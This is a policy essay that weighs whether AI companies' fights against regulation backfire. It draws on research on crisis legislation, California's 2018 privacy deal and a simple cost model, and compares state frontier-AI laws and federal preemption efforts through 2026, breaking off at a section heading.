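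This supports Leicht's point about who writes the drafts, and suggests that the drafts won't necessarily be improvised. Safety advocates have been writing bills for frontier AI since 2024, so after an accident legislators might well turn to something like SB 1047 with the audits restored. That would cost developers more than SB 53 does, but it might also protect the public better. Populist critics have proposals ready too, and if job losses prompted the legislation, legislators would probably turn to those first.

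Once the window opens, companies have less control over what happens. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) sums up a book about corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan by saying that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence business has over its rules. Political scientists call this degree of public concern salience. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. In a later article on populism, Culpepper adds that attacks on experts and elites turn the usual strengths of business into political weaknesses, though companies still get their way on matters that few people follow.

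If an industry's influence falls as public attention rises, it should settle on rules while few people are watching. Leicht suggests that the tech right stayed out of the July 2025 moratorium fight partly because the issue had become too prominent to win. But Culpepper's finding implies that companies lose influence as attention rises whether or not they fought earlier, so an early settlement helps them only if it survives once they are weaker.

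*Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, makes the best-known argument that laws passed after a crisis are bad ones. Romano argues that after a financial crash, legislators who want to be re-elected can't be seen doing nothing, but nobody yet knows what caused the crash, so they pass whatever proposals are already available. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Reformers had for some time promoted its rules on audit committees and on the other services auditors can provide to companies they audit, and Romano says researchers had found little evidence that such rules improved companies' performance or prevented bad audits.

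Romano considers the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the response to the global financial crisis, even worse. It is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking act of 1933, and required regulators to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies. Within a year they had missed 104 deadlines. Bad financial laws are also slow to change. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's most expensive requirements. It took decades to repeal the 1933 act's separation of commercial and investment banking, despite what Romano describes as substantial agreement that the separation was a mistake.

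Page counts are a poor measure of quality, since Dodd-Frank covered far more of the financial system than the 1933 act did. A fair test would compare how well laws passed in crises and laws passed in calm periods achieved their purposes, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Romano's account of the legislators' incentives is more persuasive than her evidence about how the laws turned out.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform follows crashes, but argues that the financial industry normally wins because it is small, rich and cohesive, while investors are numerous, scattered and have little reason to organise. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public for a while. Once it passes, the industry regains its influence, regulators enforce the new law half-heartedly, and legislators weaken it.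 Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, waiting for a calm moment to legislate means getting no law.

Dodd-Frank's later history fits the curve fairly well. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had about $209 billion in assets.

If Coffee is right, accelerationists have less to fear from a harsh law, because they can expect to weaken it over time. Safety advocates have more reason to keep good drafts ready for a crisis and less reason to concede much beforehand. The comparison seems apt because the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are even more scattered than investors.

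Governments' reaction to an AI disaster is hard to predict. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online post, compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which American regulators made reactors much harder to build. The post argues that the covid-19 pandemic produced no similar crackdown because voters had no company to blame, whereas after an AI disaster they would. Commenters replied that experts might argue for a year over whether AI had caused the disaster, and that Congress might accidentally outlaw promising safety work. American utilities had also been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the Three Mile Island accident, which complicates the comparison.

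A policy window can open without a catastrophe. In California, one rich man and a filing deadline were enough to open one. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), which covers laws from 1913 to 2020, argues that crises are only one kind of unpredictable event that can set off major legislation.

### California's 2018 privacy law

In early 2017 Congress repealed federal rules that required internet providers to get customers' consent before selling sensitive data such as browsing history. California assemblyman Ed Chau responded with AB 375, which would have restored much the same protection in the state. The bill applied only to internet providers, but Google and Facebook, through a trade group called the Internet Association, joined AT&T, Verizon and Comcast in opposing it, according to EFF, a digital rights organisation that campaigned for the bill. New America's *As California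 Drops Broadband Privacy (for Now), D.C. Picks It Up* (2017) reported that the state Senate ended its session in mid-September without voting on it.

By then Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, was working on something much broader, a privacy law that would have covered many kinds of businesses, including Google and Facebook. A conversation with a Google engineer had left him worried about how much companies knew about him. He spent nearly $3.5 million to put the law on the November 2018 ballot, according to CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018). The law was already drafted and his campaign was under way when news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users, which gave him a focusing event.

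Companies called the measure unworkable, and there were rumors in Sacramento that they would spend $100 million to defeat it. They had raised $2.15 million when it was withdrawn, according to Ballotpedia's *Californians could vote on ballot initiative expanding consumer information law* (2019). Some companies wanted to fight, some wanted to compromise, and others thought the measure didn't concern them.

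State law lets the sponsors of a ballot measure withdraw it in return for a deal with the legislature, but in 2018 the deadline was 28 June. Serious negotiations began only about two weeks before that. Chau and Senator Bob Hertzberg replaced the text of AB 375, the failed broadband bill, with the negotiated text, and the public had less than a week to read it.

Hardly anyone liked the bill. *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill (2018)*, an Associated Press story from that Tuesday, reports that the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee supported it but said it had an "enormous" number of problems. The California Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist called it "deeply flawed" but the ballot measure "even worse". For the same reason, the Internet Association promised not to block the bill. Legislators can amend their own laws much more easily than laws that voters have passed,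 and companies had until 2020, when AB 375 would take effect, to ask for changes. That Thursday, the Senate passed the bill 36 to 0 and the Assembly 73 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed it less than two hours later, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure.

A later committee analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1760* (2019), lists what each side gained in the bargain.

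| | Mactaggart's ballot measure | AB 375 as passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers can have their data deleted | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Consumers can see the data itself | No, only the categories | Yes |
| Companies need consent to sell data on under-16s | No | Yes |
| Companies must name the firms that receive data | Yes | No, only the categories |
| Consumers can sue | Broadly | Only over certain data breaches |
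| Public enforcement | Any public prosecutor | State attorney general only |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

For Google and Facebook, the law was costlier than the bill they had helped to stop a year earlier, which would not have applied to them. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019), a study for the attorney general, put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion across all businesses. That is probably much too high, because the estimate assumes that almost 75 per cent of the state's businesses hold lists of more than 50,000 consumers, as CDP Institute's *CCPA Compliance Could Cost $55 Billion* points out. The law was not obviously less effective, though. It was worse for the industry but not for everyone, because it gave Californians rights over their data that people in other states did not have.

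Mactaggart filed his measure before the companies killed the first AB 375, a broadband privacy bill, so its defeat can't have been what prompted him. *The Consumer Right to Privacy Act of 2018* (Mactaggart, 2017) gives the filing date as 1 September, two weeks before the bill stalled. Passing the bill would not have satisfied him either, since it did not regulate Google or Facebook. But a longer record of obstruction seems to have mattered. Mactaggart told CapRadio that legislators could have dealt with privacy at any time in the previous 25 years, and that the big technology companies had made sure they never did.

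The case also counts against Leicht's prediction that opponents will have no say in the eventual law. The companies had opposed regulation for years, yet in two weeks of bargaining they still got rid of most private lawsuits and all but one public enforcer. Mactaggart's latest amendments were removed from the bill two days before the vote, after a coalition funded by technology companies complained.

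Other industries used the same deadline to escape regulation. Soda companies spent more than $7 million on a ballot measure that would have made all local taxes harder to raise, and withdrew it when the legislature banned new local soda taxes for twelve years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). Rushed lawmaking favours whichever side has a believable threat and a finished text, which is sometimes the industry.

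### A simple model of the choice

The following model uses made-up numbers to illustrate what has to be true for opposing regulation to be a mistake. It counts only the cost to the industry.

Suppose a mild rule would cost the industry *m* a year and a harsh one *M*. If the industry accepts the mild rule, it starts paying at once, and after *T* years there is a chance *r* that legislators replace the rule with a harsh one. If the industry fights, it spends *L* on the campaign and has no rule for *T* years. It then gets a harsh rule with a chance of *q*, and otherwise a mild one. Everyone stops counting after *H* years. The expected costs are:

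Accepting: *Tm* + (*H* − *T*)[*m* + *r*(*M* − *m*)]

Fighting: *L* + (*H* − *T*)[*m* + *q*(*M* − *m*)]

Fighting therefore loses when

*L* + (*H* − *T*)(*q* − *r*)(*M* − *m*) > *Tm*

The left-hand side is what the industry spends on the campaign, plus how much harsher it can expect the rules to be because it fought. The right-hand side is what it saves by delaying a mild rule.

Suppose that, over a ten-year period, a mild rule would cost the industry 1 unit a year and a harsh one 5. A campaign costing 0.2 would delay regulation by three years, for a net saving of 2.8. A harsh rule would cost 4 units a year more than a mild one for the remaining seven years, or 28 in total. Fighting breaks even if it raises the chance of a harsh rule by 10 percentage points (2.8 ÷ 28). If fighting would raise that chance from 10 to 30 per cent, the industry should accept the mild rule.

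The backfire argument works only if fighting regulation itself makes harsh rules more likely. If a crisis is coming and the chance of a harsh rule is 60 per cent whatever the industry does, the industry's expected loss is 26.8 if it accepts regulation and 24 if it fights. At 90 per cent both losses are higher, but the loss from fighting is still 2.8 lower. An industry that will get a harsh law anyway is better off having three years without one first. Warning accelerationists that a backlash is inevitable therefore gives them, by itself, a reason to prefer delay.

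The more likely a crisis is, the more any effect of fighting regulation matters. Suppose that harsh rules come only after a crisis, and that having fought regulation raises the chance of a harsh response from 50 to 70 per cent. If the chance of a crisis is 50 per cent, fighting adds 10 percentage points to the overall chance of harsh rules, which is exactly the break-even level. If the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent, fighting adds only 2 percentage points and is still the better choice.

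The break-even point depends a lot on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption changed | Fighting must raise the chance of a harsh rule by more than |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 |
| The harsh rule costs 2 a year, not 5 | 0.40 |
| The harsh rule costs 5 a year for three years, then erodes to 2 | 0.18 |
| The fight buys five years, not three | 0.24 |
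| The industry looks five years ahead, not ten | 0.35 |
| A 40 per cent chance of no rule at all replaces some of the chance of a mild one after a fight | 0.20 |
| The mild rule would cost 3 a year during the delay, then 1 | 0.31 |

Campaign spending barely changes the break-even point, which would be 0.11 if the fight cost nothing. A hundred-million-dollar super PAC may be a waste of money, but the industry is so large that this expense isn't what would make fighting a mistake.

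Leicht's essay suggests several ways that fighting regulation could make harsh rules more likely, some more convincing than others. One is that mild rules would prevent the disaster that brings on the harsh ones. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a half-joking post, likewise argues that accelerationists should accept some caution now because they otherwise risk a public reaction like the one after Chernobyl, which could hold AI back for decades. This argument works only if the mild rule is good enough to prevent disasters. A duty to publish a safety plan might prevent a few, but a rule strong enough to prevent most of them would probably cost more than 1 a year in the model, and accelerationists would no longer consider it mild.

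A modest law might satisfy enough voters to reduce the pressure for regulation if they were all worried about the same thing. But a law on catastrophic risk does nothing for people who are angry about electricity bills or afraid for their jobs, which is presumably why Leicht wants a labour policy in the package. Opponents of regulation would therefore have to concede more than supporters of a narrow safety law tend to assume.

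The fight can also make AI a bigger political issue. Leicht argues that when a super PAC attacks a moderate legislator, the legislator becomes better known, opposing donors start spending, and people who disagreed about much else begin working together. The cryptocurrency industry's similar campaign was very successful, but few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians had little to gain by opposing the industry. This growth in political attention seems the most plausible of Leicht's mechanisms, partly because it doesn't require mild rules to prevent anything. It is also the easiest to check against events, including the state laws, federal negotiations and White House decisions of 2026.

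### Reasons to fight anyway

Many opponents of regulation believe that accepting a mild rule makes a harsh one more likely. In the model, this means that *r* is larger than *q*, so accepting leaves them worse off both now and later. Once a state has a law, it has officials to enforce that law, and their incident reports provide evidence for a stricter one. Legislators who want to cover more companies only have to lower a threshold.

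California's privacy law looks like a case of this. In April 2019, before AB 375 had taken effect, privacy groups were backing a bill to require companies to get consent before sharing anyone's data. The bill failed. In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, another Mactaggart measure, which created a separate agency to write and enforce the privacy rules. In *California Privacy Protection Agency*, the California Chamber of Commerce complains that this undid a major part of the deal only two years after companies had accepted it.

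However, the companies' alternative in 2018 was to fight the ballot measure. Had they lost, they would have immediately faced private lawsuits and many more enforcers, under a law the legislature could not easily soften. Proposition 24 shows that a compromise may not hold, but not that the companies would have done better without one. Accelerationists who worry about this should care most about whether a deal binds the people who might break it. A federal law could at least bar states from adding stricter rules, although a later Congress could still change it.

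Another reason to fight regulation is that policymakers can learn more by waiting. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, published in The Regulatory Review, Romano argues that financial policymakers should hold off until they have enough information to choose well. The argument is stronger for AI, which is changing faster than banking. In the model, suppose acceptance carries a 10 per cent chance of a harsh rule, and legislators who wait can write a mild rule that costs half as much. Fighting then becomes the worse choice only if it raises the chance of a harsh rule by more than about 19 percentage points, nearly twice the earlier threshold.

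But delay helps only if someone uses the time to learn, and outsiders learn about frontier models largely from what developers disclose. An industry that fights disclosure keeps legislators ignorant, then cites their ignorance as a reason to wait. Congress also has to learn enough before a crisis occurs. Romano's remedy for financial laws would suit AI fairly well. She wants the laws to include an expiry date, so that legislators have to review them, and to let regulators grant exemptions. For accelerationists, an expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last, but safety advocates would have to win the same vote again, perhaps when few people were paying attention.

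Some opponents may also want only a delay. A company racing to build the most capable model, or preparing to sell shares to the public, may value the next three years far more than the seven after them. Someone who believes, as Andreessen does, that slowing AI leads to deaths will value them even more. The table's rows for a shorter horizon and for a rule that is especially costly early on show how easily this changes the answer.

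Delay can also make an industry too popular to restrict. In 2015 New York's mayor dropped a plan to limit the number of new ride-hailing cars after Uber campaigned against it. In 2018 the city imposed a cap and minimum pay for drivers, which together were stricter than the plan Uber had defeated. But by then the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and the cap left those cars on the road, so the delay probably still benefited Uber.

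The people who fund the fight against regulation may not be the ones who suffer if it fails. An investor can sell before a harsh law arrives, while a company that only uses AI and never gave to a super PAC still has to comply. Leicht accepts that Leading the Future and its most committed funders will not change course, so he appeals to other people with money in technology. They have much to lose if the industry's political allies collapse, and have so far left the politics to others.

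## What became of the state laws that the industry fought?

Leicht's forecast about Congress can't be checked before about 2028, but state legislatures move faster. Since 2024, AI companies, their investors and eventually the White House have fought AI bills in several states. In California, New York and Colorado, a second text has already followed that can be compared with the first. So far the industry's strategy has worked better than Leicht's argument suggests, though a law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 may be an early sign that it is becoming less effective.

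### California's strict bill and its milder successor

Google and Meta publicly opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI joined them in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Microsoft was officially neutral. The trade group TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also opposed the bill. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) described Andreessen Horowitz as the bill's fiercest opponent. In open letters and press articles, people at the firm and at companies it backs claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Lovely, a journalist, openly favored the bill, but the draft's wording supports the article's criticism of that claim.

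The bill had passed the state Senate almost unopposed, so its opponents concentrated on Governor Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto it. According to *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, a post in Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979. Supporters therefore tried to make the bill easier to sign. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped a proposed new agency, and limited the main fines to violations that had caused harm or threatened public safety. Anthropic, the only major developer to offer its support in return for changes, got most of what it wanted, though it failed to make audits optional. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone was using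 them in risky settings.

The experts Newsom then convened strongly emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, worked their findings into SB 53 the following summer. One draft still required annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*, but that requirement was gone by the time Newsom signed the bill, exactly a year after his veto.

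The comparison below uses California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which is the text that legislators sent to Newsom, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is a copy of the later law from a database of AI legislation.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, at any cost |
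| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | In place before training; must meet a duty of reasonable care | Published and followed, but the company decides what to promise |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No release or commercial use | No ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No such duty |
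| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| What else the attorney general can seek | Damages and court orders | Nothing |
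| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors generally | Staff who work on the most serious safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |

The industry did better under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047 on nearly every provision. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. But SB 53 is tougher in a few places. The state can fine a large company for ignoring its own safety plan even if nothing goes wrong. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and the large ones must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also covers companies that reach the computing threshold cheaply, which could have escaped SB 1047.

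SB 53 is even less strict than the bill Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Anthropic wanted companies to write their safety plans as they saw fit, but to share liability if a substandard plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 requires the plans but omits that liability rule, leaving victims to rely on ordinary law.

The opponents gained little time. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, but its audits and main fines would have started only in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. They mostly gained a law that is cheaper to comply with. SB 53 also stops cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

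Opponents who fear that any law will lead to stricter ones can still find something to worry about in the act. In it, the legislature declared that it might need to legislate further if smaller companies' models became dangerous. From 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

### New York copies California, with additions

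New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted a law that New York could copy. The bill's sponsors had already made concessions. The New York State Senate's early print of the bill had a section on employees' rights and mentioned audit reports, but the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has neither. It still barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

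Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace almost all of the bill's text with California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she first treated this as her final offer, which the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, could not accept. The two sides eventually agreed to use California's text as the base and add to it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to both pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Frazier had made a similar complaint about the word "unreasonable".

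She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Which companies have the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
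| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $1 million |
| Developers must register and pay a fee | No | Yes | No |
| Regulator may add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists audits and whistleblower protection among the things the 2026 amendments removed. Legislators had already dropped both before the June vote, so safety advocates lost somewhat less in the amendments than the guide suggests.

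The amendments still weakened the law a good deal. They cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent and removed the ban on risky releases. The revenue test leaves out well-funded laboratories that earn little, and probably some Chinese developers. The industry also gained about nine months, because the amended law takes effect in January 2027, while the original would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after signing.

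Only in New York did the bargaining add some burdens on companies while easing others. Under the June 2025 bill, reports would have gone to existing officials, and nobody would have had the power to write rules. The final law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, and charges large developers for the office's costs. The office may consider further reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature. Gounardes counted the office among the sponsors' gains. Bores said that some in the industry had presented SB 53 as the most a state should demand, and that New York had proved them wrong.

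Whether the industry got a good deal depends on how the office uses its powers. If the office mostly files reports, companies have traded a ban and a $30 million fine for some paperwork. But a more ambitious superintendent could make the law stricter every few years, as opponents of mild rules predict.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when companies use them to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It covered ordinary businesses that use such systems as well as the developers, so it is closer to the state rules Crenshaw complains about than to SB 1047. Companies would have had a duty of care, and would have had to assess their systems' risks and report them to the attorney general. Each violation could have cost up to $20,000.

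Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to simplify it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried and failed in the 2025 regular session. That August, Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

On Sunday 24 August a compromise seemed close. Consumer groups, unions, educators and many businesses supported it, but by Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over how liable developers and their customers should be when an AI system discriminates, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main sponsor, blamed the technology companies. He told the Senate that they disliked the compromise so much that they would rather return to the 2024 law,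 according to the Kiowa County Press. Without a deal, he postponed the law to 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). Another sponsor, Representative Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest.

Colorado replaced the act less than nine months after Business Law Today argued that the technology companies had won nothing because the act was still standing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked a federal court to block it, and the attorney general had agreed not to enforce it for the time being. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

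The new law, due to start in January 2027, relies mainly on notice. A company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain within 30 days what part the system played. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

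These rights give a rejected job applicant some protection. Whoever reviews the decision must have the authority to overturn it and may not simply defer to the machine. But an applicant who never suspects discrimination is unlikely to ask for a review, whereas the old law would have required the company to look for discrimination itself.

Colorado is the hardest case for the backfire argument. Technology companies rejected a compromise that many other businesses had accepted, and nine months later they got better terms on the point in dispute. The new law divides liability in discrimination cases according to fault, and developers are generally not liable when a customer uses a system in ways the developer did not intend. Rodriguez came to call his first law "pretty aggressive", as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported. Coffee expects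 an industry to wear down a law once public attention has moved on, but in Colorado the industry did so before the law took effect.

### Utah, Connecticut and Illinois

The White House seems to have been the decisive opponent in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in 2026. It had the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also required large developers to have a child-protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. A House committee approved it without dissent.

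On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Unlike Hochul, the White House offered no alternative text, so Fiefia had nothing to bargain over.

On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He will sit in the chamber that stopped his bill. A margin that wide probably had several causes besides any backlash, but it does show that a Republican could defy a Republican White House on AI safety and still win easily among Republican voters. Other legislators in conservative states may have noticed. If Fiefia gets a similar bill through in 2027, the letter will have delayed the law by about a year.

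Opponents of AI regulation got less in Connecticut. Governor Ned Lamont helped stop AI bills in 2024 and 2025 after the state Senate passed them, but in 2026 he signed SB 5 despite a request to veto it. Requesting a veto takes very little effort, so the request's failure is weak evidence about what a campaign as large as the one against SB 1047 would have achieved.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

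SB 1047, a draft of SB 53 and the first version of RAISE all required audits, but none of those requirements became law. Companies that avoided audits in California will now face them in Illinois, because they are unlikely to give up one of the country's largest states. Illinois is therefore the best evidence any state has produced for Leicht's argument, although its audits will start two years later than SB 1047 would have required.

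### Did the opposition backfire?

Opponents have been much better at softening laws than at stopping them from spreading. In California, New York and Colorado, the final text dropped the duties that companies disliked most, and the industry gained between nine months and a year. Yet the number of states with a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models rose from zero in August 2025 to three by the end of July 2026. New York gave companies less time to report an incident than California did and created a regulator with more power. Illinois then added audits.

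These cases are a weak test of Leicht's argument. He warns the industry against fighting *moderate* rules, and SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and Colorado's first law were all considerably stricter. Fighting a strict bill and getting a mild law is a good result for the industry, but it doesn't show that fighting mild laws is safe. A better test would be cases where opponents rejected moderate rules. Most of the largest developers opposed SB 53, but they lost, so their opposition caused no delay that anyone could regret. The Colorado companies that rejected the compromise of August 2025 came out ahead. Utah's HB 286 was moderate by most standards, and its opponents won, but nobody knows yet what will replace it.

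It is also hard to tell how much the opposition affected these outcomes. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 for his own reasons even if the companies had stayed silent. Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so a final law can be milder than the first draft even if the lobbying had no effect. Opponents also put most of their effort into the strictest bills, which have the most room to be weakened.

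The outcomes in different states are also connected. Hochul's rewrite copied California's law, so New York's milder text is largely a second effect of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. If he had signed that bill, Hochul might have had a stricter model to copy. The veto therefore looks more valuable to the industry than California's law alone suggests, and there are fewer separate tests of the industry's strategy.

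At least three explanations fit what happened in Illinois. The industry's fight against audits elsewhere may have made legislators more determined to require them, as the backfire argument predicts. The mild laws in California and New York may have made a stricter one easier to pass. Or Illinois legislators may have thought audits more necessary by 2026, when models had become far more capable. The industry never both fought and accepted the same mild rule in any one state, so we can't tell from these cases whether fighting made harsh rules more likely.

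None of these states was responding to an AI disaster, so their laws show only how well the industry bargains in fairly calm conditions. If Culpepper is right, the industry would do worse when many voters are paying attention.

Opponents would also disagree about which of these results were victories. A developer that mainly feared damages, large fines and a ban on releases got what it wanted in California and New York. An investor who wanted no frontier rules at all has succeeded only in Utah. Companies that were waiting for Congress to override the states may not care much what a state law contains, as long as it takes effect late.

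Businesses that complain about fifty sets of rules should be happier with New York's adoption of California's definitions than with the audits in Illinois. By that standard, Utah's HB 286 should have been one of the easier bills to accept, because a company already complying with California's SB 53 would have had little left to do except write the child-protection plan. The White House still called the bill unfixable, which suggests that it objected to Utah having any such law, no matter how closely the text matched California's.

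## Did waiting get the industry better terms for a federal law?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the federal compromises available to companies that opposed AI rules mostly got worse for them. These companies only had to stop bills in the states, but they needed Congress to pass one, because only a federal statute can reliably override state laws. Delay therefore hurts them more in Washington. While Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force and legislatures add new ones, so turning down a federal compromise makes sense only if a better one is likely to come along.

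### Preemption with nothing in return

Senator Ted Cruz led the first attempt, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters put the measure in a budget bill, which opponents can't filibuster. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the measure's opponents. The vote understates the measure's support, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a deal to save it collapsed.

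Republicans tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. By 3 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was saying that the provision "was not going to get in", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Lieu also hinted at a deal. He didn't oppose overriding state AI laws, and he thought a patchwork of them was inefficient, but he first wanted a "reasonable standard", which neither attempt in 2025 contained.

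President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some broadband money from the states that have them, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, lists exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

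The order has done little to remove state laws, and Illinois has since added one. The litigation may have helped in Colorado, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the state replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled on xAI and the Justice Department's suits.

On 20 March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for a national AI law. It called for preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed any new federal regulator for AI. States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. They could also decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. In return, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the framework offered protections for children, measures on energy costs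 and a way for people to stop unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, was already working on a similar bill.

These concessions suited populist critics better than safety advocates. On frontier models, the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the models, and that they plan for any dangers in consultation with developers. Developers would have had no new obligations. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), a law firm alert, adds that the framework was nonbinding and warned against vague standards and open-ended liability.

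### The first offer with duties attached

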